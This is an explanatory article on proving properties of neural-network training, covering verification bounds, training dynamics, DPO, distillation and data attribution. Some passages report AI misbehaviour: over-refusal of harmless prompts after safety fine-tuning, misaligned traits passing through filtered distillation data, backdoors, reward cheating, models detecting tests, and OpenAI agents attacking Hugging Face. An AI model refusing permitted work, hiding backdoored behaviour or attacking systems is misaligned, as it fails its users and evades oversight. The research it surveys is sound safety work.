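# Formal guarantees on the training of neural networks

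## What a guarantee about training would have to say

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. For an input x, the network computes an output f(x; θ), such as a label for an image or a set of probabilities for the next word of a text. A developer picks starting values for the parameters, usually at random, and a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs on a collection of examples are from the desired outputs. A program then trains the network by making many small changes to θ to lower the loss. No one chooses the final parameters one by one or writes down the model's behaviour beforehand.

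A formal guarantee on training is a proved statement about what training can produce. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program or circuit meets a written requirement on every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. For ordinary software, the proof can use the design, because a person decided what each part was for. The parameters of a trained network have no such design, so a proof has to work from the parameters themselves or from the procedure that produced them.

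### The training step

The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L(θ), lists for each parameter how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter slightly in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss, provided the move is small enough. One training step makes one such move:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t))

Here t is the step number and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. For large networks, each step usually uses only a batch, a small sample of the examples, because computing the gradient over all of them requires too much computation. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, along with the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as η.

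A network with a single parameter w is enough to see this at work. Let f(x) = w·x, and let the loss on an example with input x and desired output y be ½(wx − y)². Take two examples, a = (1, 1) and b = (2, 1), so that the inputs 1 and 2 should both give the output 1. The gradient on one example is (wx − y)·x, which comes to w − 1 for a and 4w − 2 for b, and the average of the two is 2.5w − 1.5. With η = 0.2 the training step becomes

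w → w − 0.2·(2.5w − 1.5) = 0.5w + 0.3

From w = 0 the run moves to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, halving the remaining distance to 0.6 at each step. After t steps w equals 0.6·(1 − 0.5ᵗ). At 0.6 the average gradient is zero and w stops moving. The model then gives 0.6 for the input 1 and 1.2 for the input 2. Both answers are wrong, and no straight line through the origin passes through both points. The training has still worked, because the average loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the lowest value that any w can give.

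### Three different statements

A guarantee about training could mean any of three statements, and proving one rarely proves another.

A *finished-model guarantee* is a claim that a model with the final parameters of a training run behaves well on every input in some set. With w = 0.6, for example, the output lies between 0 and 1 for every x between 0 and 1, because 0.6x is then between 0 and 0.6. The proof does not depend on how w got its value, so it would still hold if someone had set w by hand.

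An *every-outcome guarantee* covers all the models that the run could produce if its data varied within stated limits. The data might vary because an attacker altered a few examples or a contributor withdrew some. Suppose the desired output on b could have been 0 instead of 1. With 0, the same run settles at w = 0.2. A guarantee that the input 1 will give at least 0.5 holds for the model actually trained but fails for this one, so it is not an every-outcome guarantee. Proving an every-outcome guarantee requires enclosing the reachable parameter set, meaning all parameters with which the run could end. "Bounding every model that altered data could produce" explains how to do this.

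A *success guarantee* is a proof, given in advance, that training will produce a model that behaves well. Most people would like to have this guarantee, but the one-parameter network shows how it can fail even when the training itself goes perfectly. If both outputs must lie within 0.35 of the desired value 1, any w between 0.65 and 0.675 is acceptable. Training moves w from 0 towards 0.6, which minimises the average squared error but not the worst error, so w never reaches the acceptable range. It is easy to prove here that the loss converges to its minimum, but that proof would not provide a success guarantee.

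If S stands for the requirement, X for the set of inputs and Train(D) for the parameters that the run produces from the data D, the three statements look like this:

| Guarantee | Statement | What the proof starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Finished-model | For every x in X, f(x; θ*) meets S | The final parameters θ* |
| Every-outcome | For every permitted D and every x in X, f(x; Train(D)) meets S | The training procedure and the limits on the data |
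| Success | From some step T onwards, f(x; θ(t)) meets S for every x in X | The training procedure, the starting point and the data |

If only one dataset is permitted and the number of steps is fixed, one can settle the question by running the training and checking the final model. That does not help a developer who has to decide whether to start the run. An every-outcome guarantee is also easy to obtain by setting η to 0, which keeps w at 0 whatever anyone does to the data. The model is then perfectly protected against tampering but has learned nothing, so a guarantee of this kind is useful only alongside evidence that the model performs well.

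### Specifications and the methods that check them

The requirement S needs to be a *specification*, a statement precise enough to determine whether any given output complies for any given input. A verification method takes a network and a specification and reports whether it has proved that the network satisfies the specification. The method is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property, and *complete* if it proves every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never proves anything is sound. The goal is a sound method that also proves a good share of the true properties with a manageable amount of computation.

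Interval bound propagation is the simplest serious method of this sort. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer, starting from bounds on the input. Take the small network

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 1,

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both arguments are at least 0 on this range, so the true output is (x + 1) − x, which is always 1. Interval bound propagation goes as follows. Since x lies in [0, 1], x + 1 lies in [1, 2], and relu leaves that interval as it is. The other term, relu(x), lies in [0, 1]. For the difference, the smallest conceivable value is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so the method returns [0, 2].

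The bounds are loose because the intervals don't record that the two terms share an input. To reach 0, the method combines the lowest value of relu(x + 1), which occurs at x = 0, with the highest value of relu(x), which occurs at x = 1, and no single x gives both. The result is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible output and in this case many impossible ones. This makes the method sound but incomplete. It is sound because if all of [0, 2] complies with the specification, so does the true output. It is incomplete because it can confirm that the output is at most 3 but not that it is at most 1.5, although both are true.

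Suppose a full layer has weight matrix W and offsets c. If the incoming intervals have midpoints m and half-widths r, the intervals before the relu have midpoints W·m + c and half-widths |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Applying relu to both ends of each interval gives the layer's output intervals. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

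Splitting the input range recovers precision. The method returns [0.5, 1.5] on both [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], which is enough to confirm the bound of 1.5, and with n equal pieces the interval shrinks to [1 − 1/n, 1 + 1/n]. This takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of a hundred inputs gives 2¹⁰⁰ boxes to check. Another option is to train the network so that its bounds are tight, which is the idea of certified training in "Enforcing behaviour over whole regions of inputs".

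### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

The bounds above are deterministic, so they hold for every x in the range. A probabilistic guarantee allows failure with probability at most δ, and its meaning depends on what the probability is taken over. With δ = 0.001, the guarantee could allow a model that errs on one input in a thousand, or a training procedure that in one run out of a thousand produces a model that errs on every input.

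The literature uses the word "guarantee" for claims of quite different strength. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) accepts either a formal proof that a system meets its specification on all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, it accepts an estimate of such a bound, provided that the estimate converges to the right value as computation grows. Such an estimate can still be too low when someone relies on it.

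Tests also yield probabilistic statements, but weaker ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, which suggests that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. If failures are independent, however, a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles would still complete such a drive 37% of the time, and 95% confidence is possible only for a looser bound of about three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles once they are used to them, which would make the million miles weaker evidence of future safety.

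### What stands in the way

Little of the one-parameter example carries over to a real network. The formula 0.6·(1 − 0.5ᵗ) exists because the gradient is a straight-line function of w. With even one hidden layer, the parameters multiply one another, each gradient depends in a complicated way on the earlier steps, and there is generally no closed form for the run, so one has to carry it out to find where it ends. The parameter space is also far too large to search. For a model with a billion parameters, trying just two values of each would take 2 to the power of a billion checks. Also, nobody can yet write down S for many of the requirements that people care about most, such as honesty.

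Faster computers and sharper bounds would help with the other two obstacles but not with this last one, the missing specification. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observed that some of a user's intentions "may lack a simple, crisp formalization". They proposed learning the specification from people's feedback on an agent's behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains to score well with it. This may be a reasonable way to train agents, but for proof it only moves the problem to the reward model, which is itself trained. Any mistakes in what it learned would become part of the specification that the agent is proved to satisfy.

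The alternative is to define the concepts outright. A rule that an AI system must never take actions that could plausibly harm a human needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, though they point to theoretical proposals and to definitions that suit particular contexts. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of their programme, asked how anyone would construct a specification that an AI system will not exploit human psychology. The specifications that people can write today are simpler, such as that a small change to the pixels of an image must not change its label, or that a predicted risk must not fall as the dose rises.

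### Why developers want one anyway

Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that anyone who deploys an agent in the real world must supply evidence that it is sufficiently aligned, meaning that it acts as its user intends. They listed five avenues of research that might provide this evidence: design choices, testing, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They considered certainty both impossible and unnecessary.

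Testing has since become the main source of evidence, and its weakness is well documented. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. They add that, in a more extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. No amount of ordinary testing would rule out such a backdoor.

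Researchers may not regard proofs as the best use of additional funding, however. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Practical evaluation and monitoring ranked above theoretical work, and six of the top ten areas were devoted to better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The two-year horizon counts against slow theoretical programmes, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues acknowledge. The samples are also tiny, since only 53 of the 515 people invited replied, and the top area's rank is based on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. Its rank is still suggestive, because the area concerns how abilities emerge as models grow and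 aims to forecast what training will produce, using measurement rather than proof.

In 2026 the question became practical for at least one developer. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a grader's scores. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The important change in OpenAI's proposal is the timing, because an argument that must be ready before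 a run continues cannot rest on an examination of the finished model.

OpenAI proposes to base the argument on evidence and precautions, without a theorem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to clean training data of tasks that reward cheating, to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be made as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process already introduced. It also stated that the company relies heavily on security and on sandboxes,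 sealed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. A success guarantee, if anyone had one, would address that gap in alignment.

### Whether proofs can reach real-world safety

The most ambitious proposal for guarantees, Guaranteed Safe AI, is defined without reference to how the system was trained. Dalrymple and colleagues give it three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is therefore about the finished model, with the set of inputs widened to include the world in which the system acts.

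Critics attack that widening. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive what a machine will do in the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the knowledge of biology needed to prove such things to a thousand years of progress in the subject. He welcomes AI tools that write formally verified software but does not accept them as a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable AI.

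Critics and advocates disagree partly about what the advocates have promised. Dickson reads them as expecting failure rates of 0% for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the position paper, whose specifications may themselves involve probabilities of harm. The paper's definition supports him, since it allows a bound on the probability of a violation. But this only partly answers Dickson, because a sound bound on a probability needs a trustworthy world model just as much as a proof of impossibility does. Defenders also point out that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them exist. Anthropic takes a middle position in its sketches of safety cases. It considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, but says a safety case should still be a clear and checkable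 argument, ideally for a bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

Dickson's objection about symbols matters less for training, because a network and the program that trains it are already symbols, and a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs needs no model of the world. The objection does seem right about the further step of inferring "nobody comes to harm" from "the output never exceeds 1".

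One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible and non-vacuous, meaning tight enough to exclude anything of interest. Another agreed that most of the programme is in its infancy, but thought parts of it worth saving, above all the use of AI to secure software. The doubt about vacuity applies directly to training. Interval bounds widened a constant output of 1 to [0, 2] within two layers, and a training run passes through the network's layers again at every step, so the bounds can widen until they contain every output the network could give. Researchers can measure how quickly the bounds widen, which depends on the network, the data and the method.

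## How training on one example changes the answer to another

All of a network's answers depend on the same parameters, so a training step on one example also changes the answers to other inputs. When the step is small, calculus gives the approximate size of the change. Consider a network with one output and the squared loss ½(f(x; θ) − y)². The gradient of this loss is the error, f(x; θ) − y, multiplied by ∇f(x; θ), which lists how fast the output on x rises with each parameter. One training step on the example (x, y) therefore moves the parameters by

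Δθ = −η·(f(x; θ) − y)·∇f(x; θ)

If the step is small enough to ignore squares of Δθ, the output on another input x′ changes by ∇f(x′; θ)·Δθ, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Putting in Δθ gives

Δf(x′) ≈ −η·K(x′, x)·(f(x; θ) − y), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′; θ)·∇f(x; θ)

The function K is the *neural tangent kernel*. It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output on x also raise the output on x′, zero when the two outputs depend on different parameters, and negative when raising one output lowers the other.

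In the one-parameter network f(x) = w·x, the gradient of the output is x, so K(x′, x) = x′·x. A step on a = (1, 1) from w = 0 with η = 0.2 moves w to 0.2, and the answer at x = 2 rises from 0 to 0.4. The formula gives −0.2·2·(−1) = 0.4, which is exact because the output is linear in w. The kernel also explains why training settled on two wrong answers at w = 0.6, where correcting either one makes the other worse. Another step on a would move the answer at 2 from 1.2 to 1.36, further from the desired 1, while a step on b would lower the answer at 1 from 0.6 to 0.52.

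The formula is no longer exact once parameters multiply one another. Let f(x) = u·v·x and start from u = v = 0.5. A step on a raises u and v to 0.575, so the answer at 2 rises by 0.16125. The kernel is 2(u² + v²) = 1 and the error on a is −0.75, so the formula gives a rise of 0.15. The difference of 0.01125 comes from the product of the two parameter changes, and halving η would cut it to a quarter. The step also changes the kernel from 1 to about 1.32, so the next step on a will affect the answer at 2 differently. The convergence theorems in "What is proved about gradient descent over a whole run" avoid this problem by relying on conditions that keep the kernel almost fixed.

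### Three factors in a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived what one training step on an input x does to the log-probabilities π of such a model on another input x′:

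Δ log π(x′) = −η·A(x′)·K(x′, x)·G(x) + O(η²)

For a vocabulary of V tokens, G is a list of V numbers, and A and K are tables with V rows and V columns.

G is the model's probabilities on x minus the target. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, G is −0.7 for that token and equals the current probability for every other token. G shrinks towards zero as the model learns x, so later steps on x have less effect on the model's answers, both to x and to other examples.

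K is again the neural tangent kernel. It has one entry for each pair of logits, because changing the logit of one token on x can change the logit of any token on x′.

The matrix A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Raising all the logits equally does not change the probabilities, so A subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

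The last term, O(η²), covers everything that the first-order formula leaves out. It grows with η² times the squared size of the logits' gradient on x, provided that G stays bounded. Smaller steps therefore make the formula more accurate, but a developer can't tell from this term how accurate it is at the η they are using, because the notation omits a constant that nobody has computed for a real network.

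The probability of each token in a response depends on the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland therefore treat the prompt and the response so far as one input, taking the earlier tokens from the training text, and add up the effects of all the tokens in the response. The kernel then compares whole prompt-and-response pairs, so it can be used to study how learning one answer to a question affects the probability of another answer to it.

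To extend the analysis from one training step to many, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of an example on different inputs stays fairly stable during training. They tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, computing the kernel for 200 images over 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The kernel's overall size changed considerably, but after about the first 30 epochs, the ranking of which digits affected which was fairly stable. Fours and nines influenced each other strongly, and the trained network gave images of a 4 a noticeably raised probability of being a 9. Computing the full kernel for language models takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size by dividing the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the other two factors. This bound is only an estimate because the calculation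 drops the O(η²) term.

In their main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which means they trained the existing models further on a narrower set of data. Each training set contained 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a less preferred response. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the log-probabilities of more than a dozen kinds of response to 500 of the prompts.

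Training on the preferred responses raised their probability throughout. The probability of rephrasings and of unrelated English sentences, none of which appeared in training, rose slightly and then fell. The kernel links these to the training text because they are all ordinary English, so training raises their probability at first. As G shrinks, this effect weakens, and their probability falls because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. The probability of shuffled words, which resemble the training text much less, fell from the start.

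During fine-tuning, the model also became increasingly likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this explains some hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence.

The same mechanism may explain why some models refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also rejected over 20% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones was high throughout training. However, the researchers measured it on only 25 prompts of each kind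 and only for the first token of the response, and they recorded its size but not its direction. Direction can matter, since Ren and Sutherland found that training on ordinary text strongly lowered the probability of shuffled words.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues first train the model to separate the two kinds of prompt in its intermediate activations, then train it to refuse. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. They also prove an upper limit on the kernel's size that falls as the activations separate, assuming, among other things, that the network is approximately linear near its current state. Even if these assumptions hold, the kernel may not shrink as the limit falls, because it may already have been well below the limit.

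### The squeezing effect

So far each step has raised the probability of a target. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to fit a language model to human preferences, also lowers probabilities. For each prompt, it pushes the probability of a preferred response up and that of a rejected response down, relative to a reference copy of the model. Both pushes weaken the more the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference copy. Several groups had noticed that long runs of DPO make even the preferred responses less likely.

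Ren and Sutherland trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and one training step pushes down the third. A step against label y subtracts η·(1 − π) from the logit of y and adds η·π to the logit of every other label, where η is the step size and π is the probability of the label whose logit is being changed. If the step acts directly on the logits with η = 1, the probabilities become about 80.6%, 18.3% and 1.1%. The first label gains more than 10 percentage points, mostly from the second label, even though the step was meant to lower only the third.

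If the same step pushes down the first label instead, the probabilities become about 58%, 36% and 6%, so both of the others rise. The harm comes from pushing down something already unlikely. This happens often in DPO, because the responses usually come from a fixed collection written by people or by another model, and the model in training may give both responses in a pair a low probability. This effect would also help explain why DPO tends to work better on responses sampled from the model itself.

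For logistic regression, the simplest classifier with a softmax output, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected label's probability falls and that the probability of the most likely other label rises. They also describe finer trends, such as the effect being stronger when the probabilities are more concentrated, but don't claim that these always hold.

In their language-model experiments, the probability of every kind of response they tracked fell during DPO. They then looked at the text formed by taking the most probable token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than that of the preferred responses in ordinary fine-tuning, which rose from −130 to −90. A model that concentrates its probability like this tends to repeat phrases, and its most probable tokens may not form a good answer.

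One remedy suggested by this explanation is to train on the rejected responses too before starting DPO, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. ChatGPT and Claude 3 judged the resulting answers against those from the usual procedure. Before DPO, the modified model won about 47% of comparisons according to either judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude, and after six epochs, 67% and 54%. The improvement supports the explanation, but its size is uncertain because the two AI judges differed by about ten points.

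Later papers look for the cause in more detail. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that penalises this curvature. For models that take both images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to easy negatives, which are rejected answers that training still pushes down too strongly when their loss is already small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the three-factor analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also has negative gradients.

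### Copying a teacher

A stronger theorem about a single training step applies to *distillation*, in which a student model trains to imitate the outputs of a teacher. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the student and teacher started from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

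For squared loss and a teacher that has moved only slightly, the first-order formula shows why. Let both models start at θ₀, and let the teacher's own training move it a short distance d, to θ₀ + d. On an input x the student's error is then about −∇f(x; θ₀)·d, so one step of imitation moves the student by

Δθ = η·(∇f(x; θ₀)·d)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The dot product of this step with the teacher's direction d is η·(∇f(x; θ₀)·d)², which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's output on x has not changed to first order, in which case the student does not move. This holds whatever the subject of x, so in principle a student could acquire a teacher's preference for certain animals by training on its answers to arithmetic problems. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, the square would be replaced by a product of two different numbers, which can be negative.

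Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on language models. In the main experiment, they prompted a teacher model to favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output not in the required format and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Other animals and trees gave similar results. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, through number sequences and through written reasoning about maths problems, even after filtering. A student built on a different base model than the teacher's usually did not acquire the trait. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both were trained from the same checkpoint.

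In a further experiment, a student learned to classify handwritten digits even though it was trained only to copy the teacher's outputs other than the ten class outputs, and saw no images of digits in training. This is close to the setting of the theorem, since the network is small and the two models start from the same parameters.

The language-model result has turned out to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small added correction, whose rank sets how complex it can be. When they tested a preference for wolves in a Qwen model, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves before training. The share was 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When they trained all of the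 parameters, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt, the share fell from 50% to 13% when the researchers left the prompt out at test time. Switching off the LoRA correction at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for the animals they tested.

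These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that one small training step moves the student in the teacher's direction. It doesn't determine how much any particular answer will change, and over many steps the student can turn away again. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to the owl and wolf experiments, because the teacher there got its trait from a prompt. Its parameters were the same as the student's starting parameters, so the student had no different parameters to move towards. The theorem applies more closely to teachers that acquired a trait through fine-tuning, which changed their parameters. It gives a reason to distrust filtering as a complete defence, but it can't be used to predict which traits will pass on in an actual training run.

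### Influence functions

A developer usually cares less about one step than about the finished model, and wants to know how its answers would differ if an example had been missing from the data. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1970s with *influence functions*, and in 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to the predictions of machine-learning models. The method adds a small extra weight ε to the loss ℓ on one example z and asks how fast the best parameters θ* move:

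dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹·∇ℓ(z; θ*)

H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the loss curves around its minimum. Multiplying the result by the gradient of any output gives the effect on that output.

In the one-parameter network, H is 2.5 and training ends at w = 0.6. Removing an example reduces its weight in the average from ½ to 0, so ε = −½. If a is removed, whose gradient at 0.6 is −0.4, the formula predicts that w falls to 0.52, and training on b alone gives 0.5. If b is removed, whose gradient is 0.4, the formula predicts that w rises to 0.68, but training on a alone gives 1.

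The second prediction is poor even though every condition of the classical theory holds. *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) explains that the derivation assumes a strongly convex objective, which has a single lowest point, and then extrapolates linearly from that point. Deleting half of the data is too large a change for the linear extrapolation to be accurate. With thousands of examples, each deletion is a much smaller change, and the approximation is usually good if the loss is convex.

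The loss of a neural network is not convex, many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that H may then have no inverse, which leaves the classical formula undefined. Researchers therefore replace H with G + λI, where G is now the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H that has no negative eigenvalues. The *damping* term λI adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry so that an inverse exists.

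Juhan Bae and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), worked out what the modified formula estimates. They called it the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained parameters θˢ and asks which θ minimises

(average of D over the training data) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖² + ε·ℓ(z; θ)

D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those at θˢ. For squared loss, it is half the squared difference between the outputs. The first two terms therefore penalize changes to the model's outputs on its training data and to its parameters. The formula estimates how the finished model would shift if one example's weight changed while the rest of the model's behaviour stayed nearly the same. It is reasonable to use this when looking for the data behind a given output, but it does not estimate what training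 without the example would have produced.

This helps explain why influence functions have done poorly in tests. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists four earlier papers that found them inaccurate for modern networks, and uses the damped Gauss–Newton version instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that the original form performs poorly in practice.

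### Differentiating through the whole run

The alternative is to differentiate the training run itself. Every step depends on the weights given to the examples, so the final parameters are a function of those weights. The chain rule gives this function's derivative, called a *metagradient*.

The one-parameter network shows why it can differ from the classical formula. Let β be the weight of b in the average loss, normally ½, and let s(t) be the rate at which w after t steps changes with β. Differentiating the training step gives

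s(t+1) = 0.5·s(t) − 0.2·(4w(t) − 2)

Starting from s(0) = 0, s takes the values 0.4, 0.36, 0.22, 0.09 and −0.005 over the next five steps and eventually settles at −0.16. Extra weight on b raises w if the run stops within four steps and lowers it if the run continues. The effect reverses because both examples pull w upwards early on, but b later pulls it back towards 0.5. The classical formula gives only the final value, −0.16.

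For a real network there is one weight for every training example, and carrying all those derivatives forward would be far too expensive. An algorithm called REPLAY, which Logan Engstrom and colleagues introduced in 2025, works backwards:

1. Compute how the quantity of interest, such as the loss on one test input, depends on the final parameters.
2. Take the last training step, restore the parameters and the batch as they were, and compute how much each example's weight contributed through that step.
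3. Work out how the quantity depends on the parameters before the step, and repeat for the step before.
4. Add up the contributions from all the steps.

Keeping a copy of the parameters at every step would take too much storage. REPLAY keeps only about log T copies for a run of T steps and recomputes the rest, for a total of roughly T + T·log T training steps.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts the effect of deleting data by computing the metagradient with all examples at full weight, then using it to extrapolate linearly to any other choice of weights. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, one metagradient is enough to make predictions for every subset of the training data.

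The researchers fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data. Otherwise, two runs on identical data can give different models, and no method could attribute that difference to the data. They then deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained the model each time, and compared the actual loss on a test input with the predicted loss. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, averaged over the test inputs. The correlation is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than a random order.

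| Model and data | Correlation with 1% of the data deleted, MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs) | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Language model (Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions) | 0.97 | No better than random guessing |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss closely, while the earlier methods were wrong by orders of magnitude. Its accuracy declined as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data, as expected of a linear approximation.

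The method must compute a separate metagradient for each test input, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, less than the earlier methods need. However, the time grows in proportion to the number of test inputs, while the time for the earlier methods hardly changes.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point was often enough, but the method then cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

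### The order of the data

Reordering the examples, like deleting them, can change the result of a run, even with the same data and settings. With single-example steps from w = 0, training the one-parameter network on a and then b gives w = 0.44, while training it on b and then a gives w = 0.52.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, estimate such differences without retraining. They run the training once in a reference order and save the parameters θ(t) after each step. For every saved θ(t) and every batch B, they compute the update Γ(θ(t), B) that the batch would have caused there and the rate ∇Γ at which this update changes with the parameters. The parameters γ(t) under a new order then follow approximately from

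γ(t+1) = γ(t) − η·[Γ(θ(t), B) + (γ(t) − θ(t))·∇Γ(θ(t), B)]

where B is the batch that the new order puts at that position. In the small example, with a and then b as the reference order, the formula gives exactly 0.52 for the reverse order, because the gradient is a straight-line function of w. In a language model it leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance between γ(t) and θ(t), and any error at one step carries over into the next. Yang and colleagues can add a second-order term to reduce the error.

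The method computes a gradient for every combination of saved parameters and batch, so a run of T batches requires T² gradient computations. Retraining in one new order requires only T. The method therefore takes less computation than retraining only when comparing more than about T orders, for instance in a search for the best one. The saved quantities are also difficult to store, so the method compresses them by random projection, which introduces a further approximation.

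### Why a high correlation is not a guarantee

The influence function predicted that the one-parameter network would end at 0.52 without a and at 0.68 without b. The true values are 0.5 and 1. The predictions are in the right order, so their rank correlation with the true values is 1. Suppose a specification requires the answer at x = 1 to be at most 0.7, whichever of the two examples a contributor withdraws. Both predictions satisfy it, but the model trained without b violates it. The calculation does not show which prediction is off by 0.02 and which is off by 0.32.

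MAGIC's results are much better evidence than a rank correlation from two cases, especially as its predictions were also close in absolute terms. But the results are only for random deletions, and they are averaged over test inputs. With enough retrained models, one could make a probabilistic statement about further random deletions from the same data. That statement would not cover a contributor who withdraws all the photographs of one kind of animal, or an attacker who picks the examples that matter most. The predictions could also fail on a few test inputs even with an average of 0.97.

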